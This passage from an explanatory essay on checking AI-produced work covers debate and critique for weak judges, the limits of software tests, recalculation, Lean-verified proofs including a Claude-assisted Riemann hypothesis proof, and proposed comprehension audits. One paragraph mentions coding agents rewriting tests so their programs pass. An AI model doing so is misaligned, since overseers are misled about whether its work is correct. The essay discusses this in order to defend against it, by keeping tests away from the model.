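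AI judges responded less predictably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Earlier research was also mixed. In Carro and colleagues' summary, debate helped most when the debaters could see a source text that the judge could not, and otherwise didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, 2026) offers a possible explanation, based on coding and logic tasks whose answers a program can check. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. Where debate failed, the judges verified much less once a critic had spoken. A single independent critique, without back-and-forth, provided most of the benefit.

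The best format may also depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges did 6.3 percent better when AI advisers worked through their disagreements together than when the advisers debated, but stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

### Running the code and redoing the sums

A critic's comment is easiest to use when it leads to a check that doesn't require trusting the critic. For software, that usually means running the program. Suppose a model writes a program that calculates an orchard's harvest from the number of rows, trees per row, trees lost, crates per tree and kilograms per crate. A tester enters 12, 20, 40, 3 and 10 and expects 6,000. A program that doesn't subtract the lost trees returns 7,200 and fails the test, even if its code and comments are clear.

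But a test covers only the case it runs. If the tester enters 0 for the trees lost, the right answer is 7,200 and the faulty program passes. If a fault affects a share q of all possible inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss it is

> (1 − q)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1 percent of inputs, 100 random tests will miss it 37 percent of the time, and 300 will miss it about 5 percent of the time. Testers rarely choose inputs at random, so they can do better by testing unusual cases, or worse by trying only easy ones. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, wrong programs often passed the students' own tests.

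Someone or something also has to specify the result a test expects. If a model misreads the task and then writes both the program and the tests, both may contain the same mistake, so the program may pass despite being wrong. A model with access to the tests might also rewrite them so that its program passes, which is a known problem with coding agents. It is safer for someone else to write the tests and keep them where the model can't access them.

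Recalculation works in a similar way for numbers. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. In the factoring example described earlier, a small model factored 1,092 but wrote a 7 in place of a 3. Multiplying its factors gives 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13 = 2,548, so a reader can tell the answer is wrong without reading the derivation.

Recalculating each line as written is a weaker check, because 240 × 30 is 7,200 even if those are the wrong numbers to multiply. To catch that mistake, the person or program has to start from the original problem and work out which quantities belong in the calculation. The checker for the artificial iGSM problems could do this because every problem came with a complete record of what depended on what. Real spreadsheets and research papers seldom have one. Rerunning a paper's analysis from the raw data can show that the reported figures are wrong, but not that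 the researchers measured the wrong thing.

### A proof that nobody could check by reading

Mathematics allows a stronger check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean, a proof assistant dating from 2013, reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand. An author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. Lean translates the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and a short list of axioms. It rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The result does not depend on how the proof reads, who wrote it or whether a model's reasoning trace was faithful.

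A calculation can be a very small theorem. In the two below, "rfl" makes Lean check that both sides evaluate to the same value.

```
theorem harvest : (12 * 20 - 40) * 30 = 6000 := rfl
theorem harvest_before_storm : (12 * 20) * 30 = 7200 := rfl
```

Lean accepts both lines because both are true. It would reject the second if that line ended in 6000. But neither line contains any information about trees or a storm, so someone who has read the orchard problem must decide which formula describes the harvest.

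The same division of labor applied to the largest proof of this kind. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and under the hypothesis all its other zeros have real part one half.

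The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean. At one line per second for eight hours a day, reading it would take about 590 days, without any time to think. Alpöge released no ordinary paper with it, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct a day later, on the basis of four checks:

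1. **The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.** It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. **The code proves that statement and not a similar one.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the statement in Mathlib and found them identical.
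4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check on university servers and published the scripts so that others could repeat it. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the roughly 1.5 million declarations the results depend on. Rubinstein also listed the axioms used, because Lean lets an author add an axiom without proving it, and someone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line that way. Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

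Checking a proof with several independent kernels makes it very unlikely that a bug in one of them let an invalid step through. But no kernel can check whether a formal statement captures the intended idea, because that depends on what people mean. For example, a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that did not exclude the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on would be false. If it accidentally excluded other zeros as well, it might be much easier to prove than the real hypothesis, and Lean would accept a valid proof of it.

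For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was small. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had published the formal statement more than a year before this proof, so nobody had shaped the statement to fit it. The paper also used the surrounding definitions to prove a known theorem about prime numbers, which is some evidence that the definitions are correct. But a company that wants to prove its payment software correct would have to write its own specification. The proof would show that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification covers everything the company needs.

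A valid proof can also make mathematicians confident that a theorem is true before they understand why. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the argument with help from several AI models, but it reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, none of which it proves outright.

### Testing whether people understand the work

For a theorem, certainty without understanding may be enough for many purposes, but it is less satisfactory when people have to decide what to do next with a system that AI helped to build. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite company figures showing that AI writes at least 75 percent of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic also reported that, as of August, Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work. "Led" means that the model completed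 most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the output, which the person could do without understanding it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, study it, and then question the people responsible. As in a thesis defense, those people would have to explain the work, without help from AI. The required depth varies:

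| Depth | What the team must explain |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the implementation behaves, and the process behind it |
| Good familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behavior |

Someone on the team must understand each important aspect, but no one has to know everything. If the team fails, it stops developing that work, and the company holds back any release that depends on it, until the team can show adequate understanding. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases.

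The audits remain a proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for leading AI systems that makes development depend on such a test. The audits may also reduce automation bias, as accountability did in one of the flight simulations described earlier. But nobody has measured how many faults they would catch. A team can understand its work well and still be wrong, and an auditor can mistake a fluent speaker for a knowledgeable one. Live questions make that mistake less likely, because the speaker can't prepare for all of them.

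As a simpler version, a conference or journal could ask for a video of an author explaining each submitted paper. This would be a weaker test than a live examination, because the author could rehearse or read a script written by a model. But it would still take a person's time for each paper, which producing a polished manuscript no longer does.

### Work with no such check

Much of the work that people give to models, such as legal strategy, policy recommendations and moral judgements, can't be checked by running a test or proving a theorem. Even a reference answer can be unreliable. For one of their datasets, Shi and colleagues counted a judgement as right if it favoured whichever of two replies the original user had preferred, although the people judging couldn't see the earlier conversation.

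Some answers can only be checked later. A forecast can't be checked until after the event, and a diagnosis may not be checkable until a biopsy is done or the patient recovers. Until then, someone might ask several models and see whether they agree, but models that share errors can agree on a wrong answer.

Research design is a particularly important gap in these checks because AI now does so much research. An experiment can run without errors and still provide no evidence for its conclusion. The models in *Tampered ML* missed many such flaws even though each pair of proposals differed in only one respect. Real proposals can have several weaknesses and no sound version to compare them with, so the paper treats its accuracy figures as optimistic.

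Checkers can still split such work into parts. They can run a paper's code, recompute its figures and look up its sources, which leaves less for a person to judge. But a person still has to judge whether the results support the conclusion. The research agent's paper that drew a sweeping conclusion from a few failed signals could have passed all of those mechanical checks, and its conclusion would have been no better supported.
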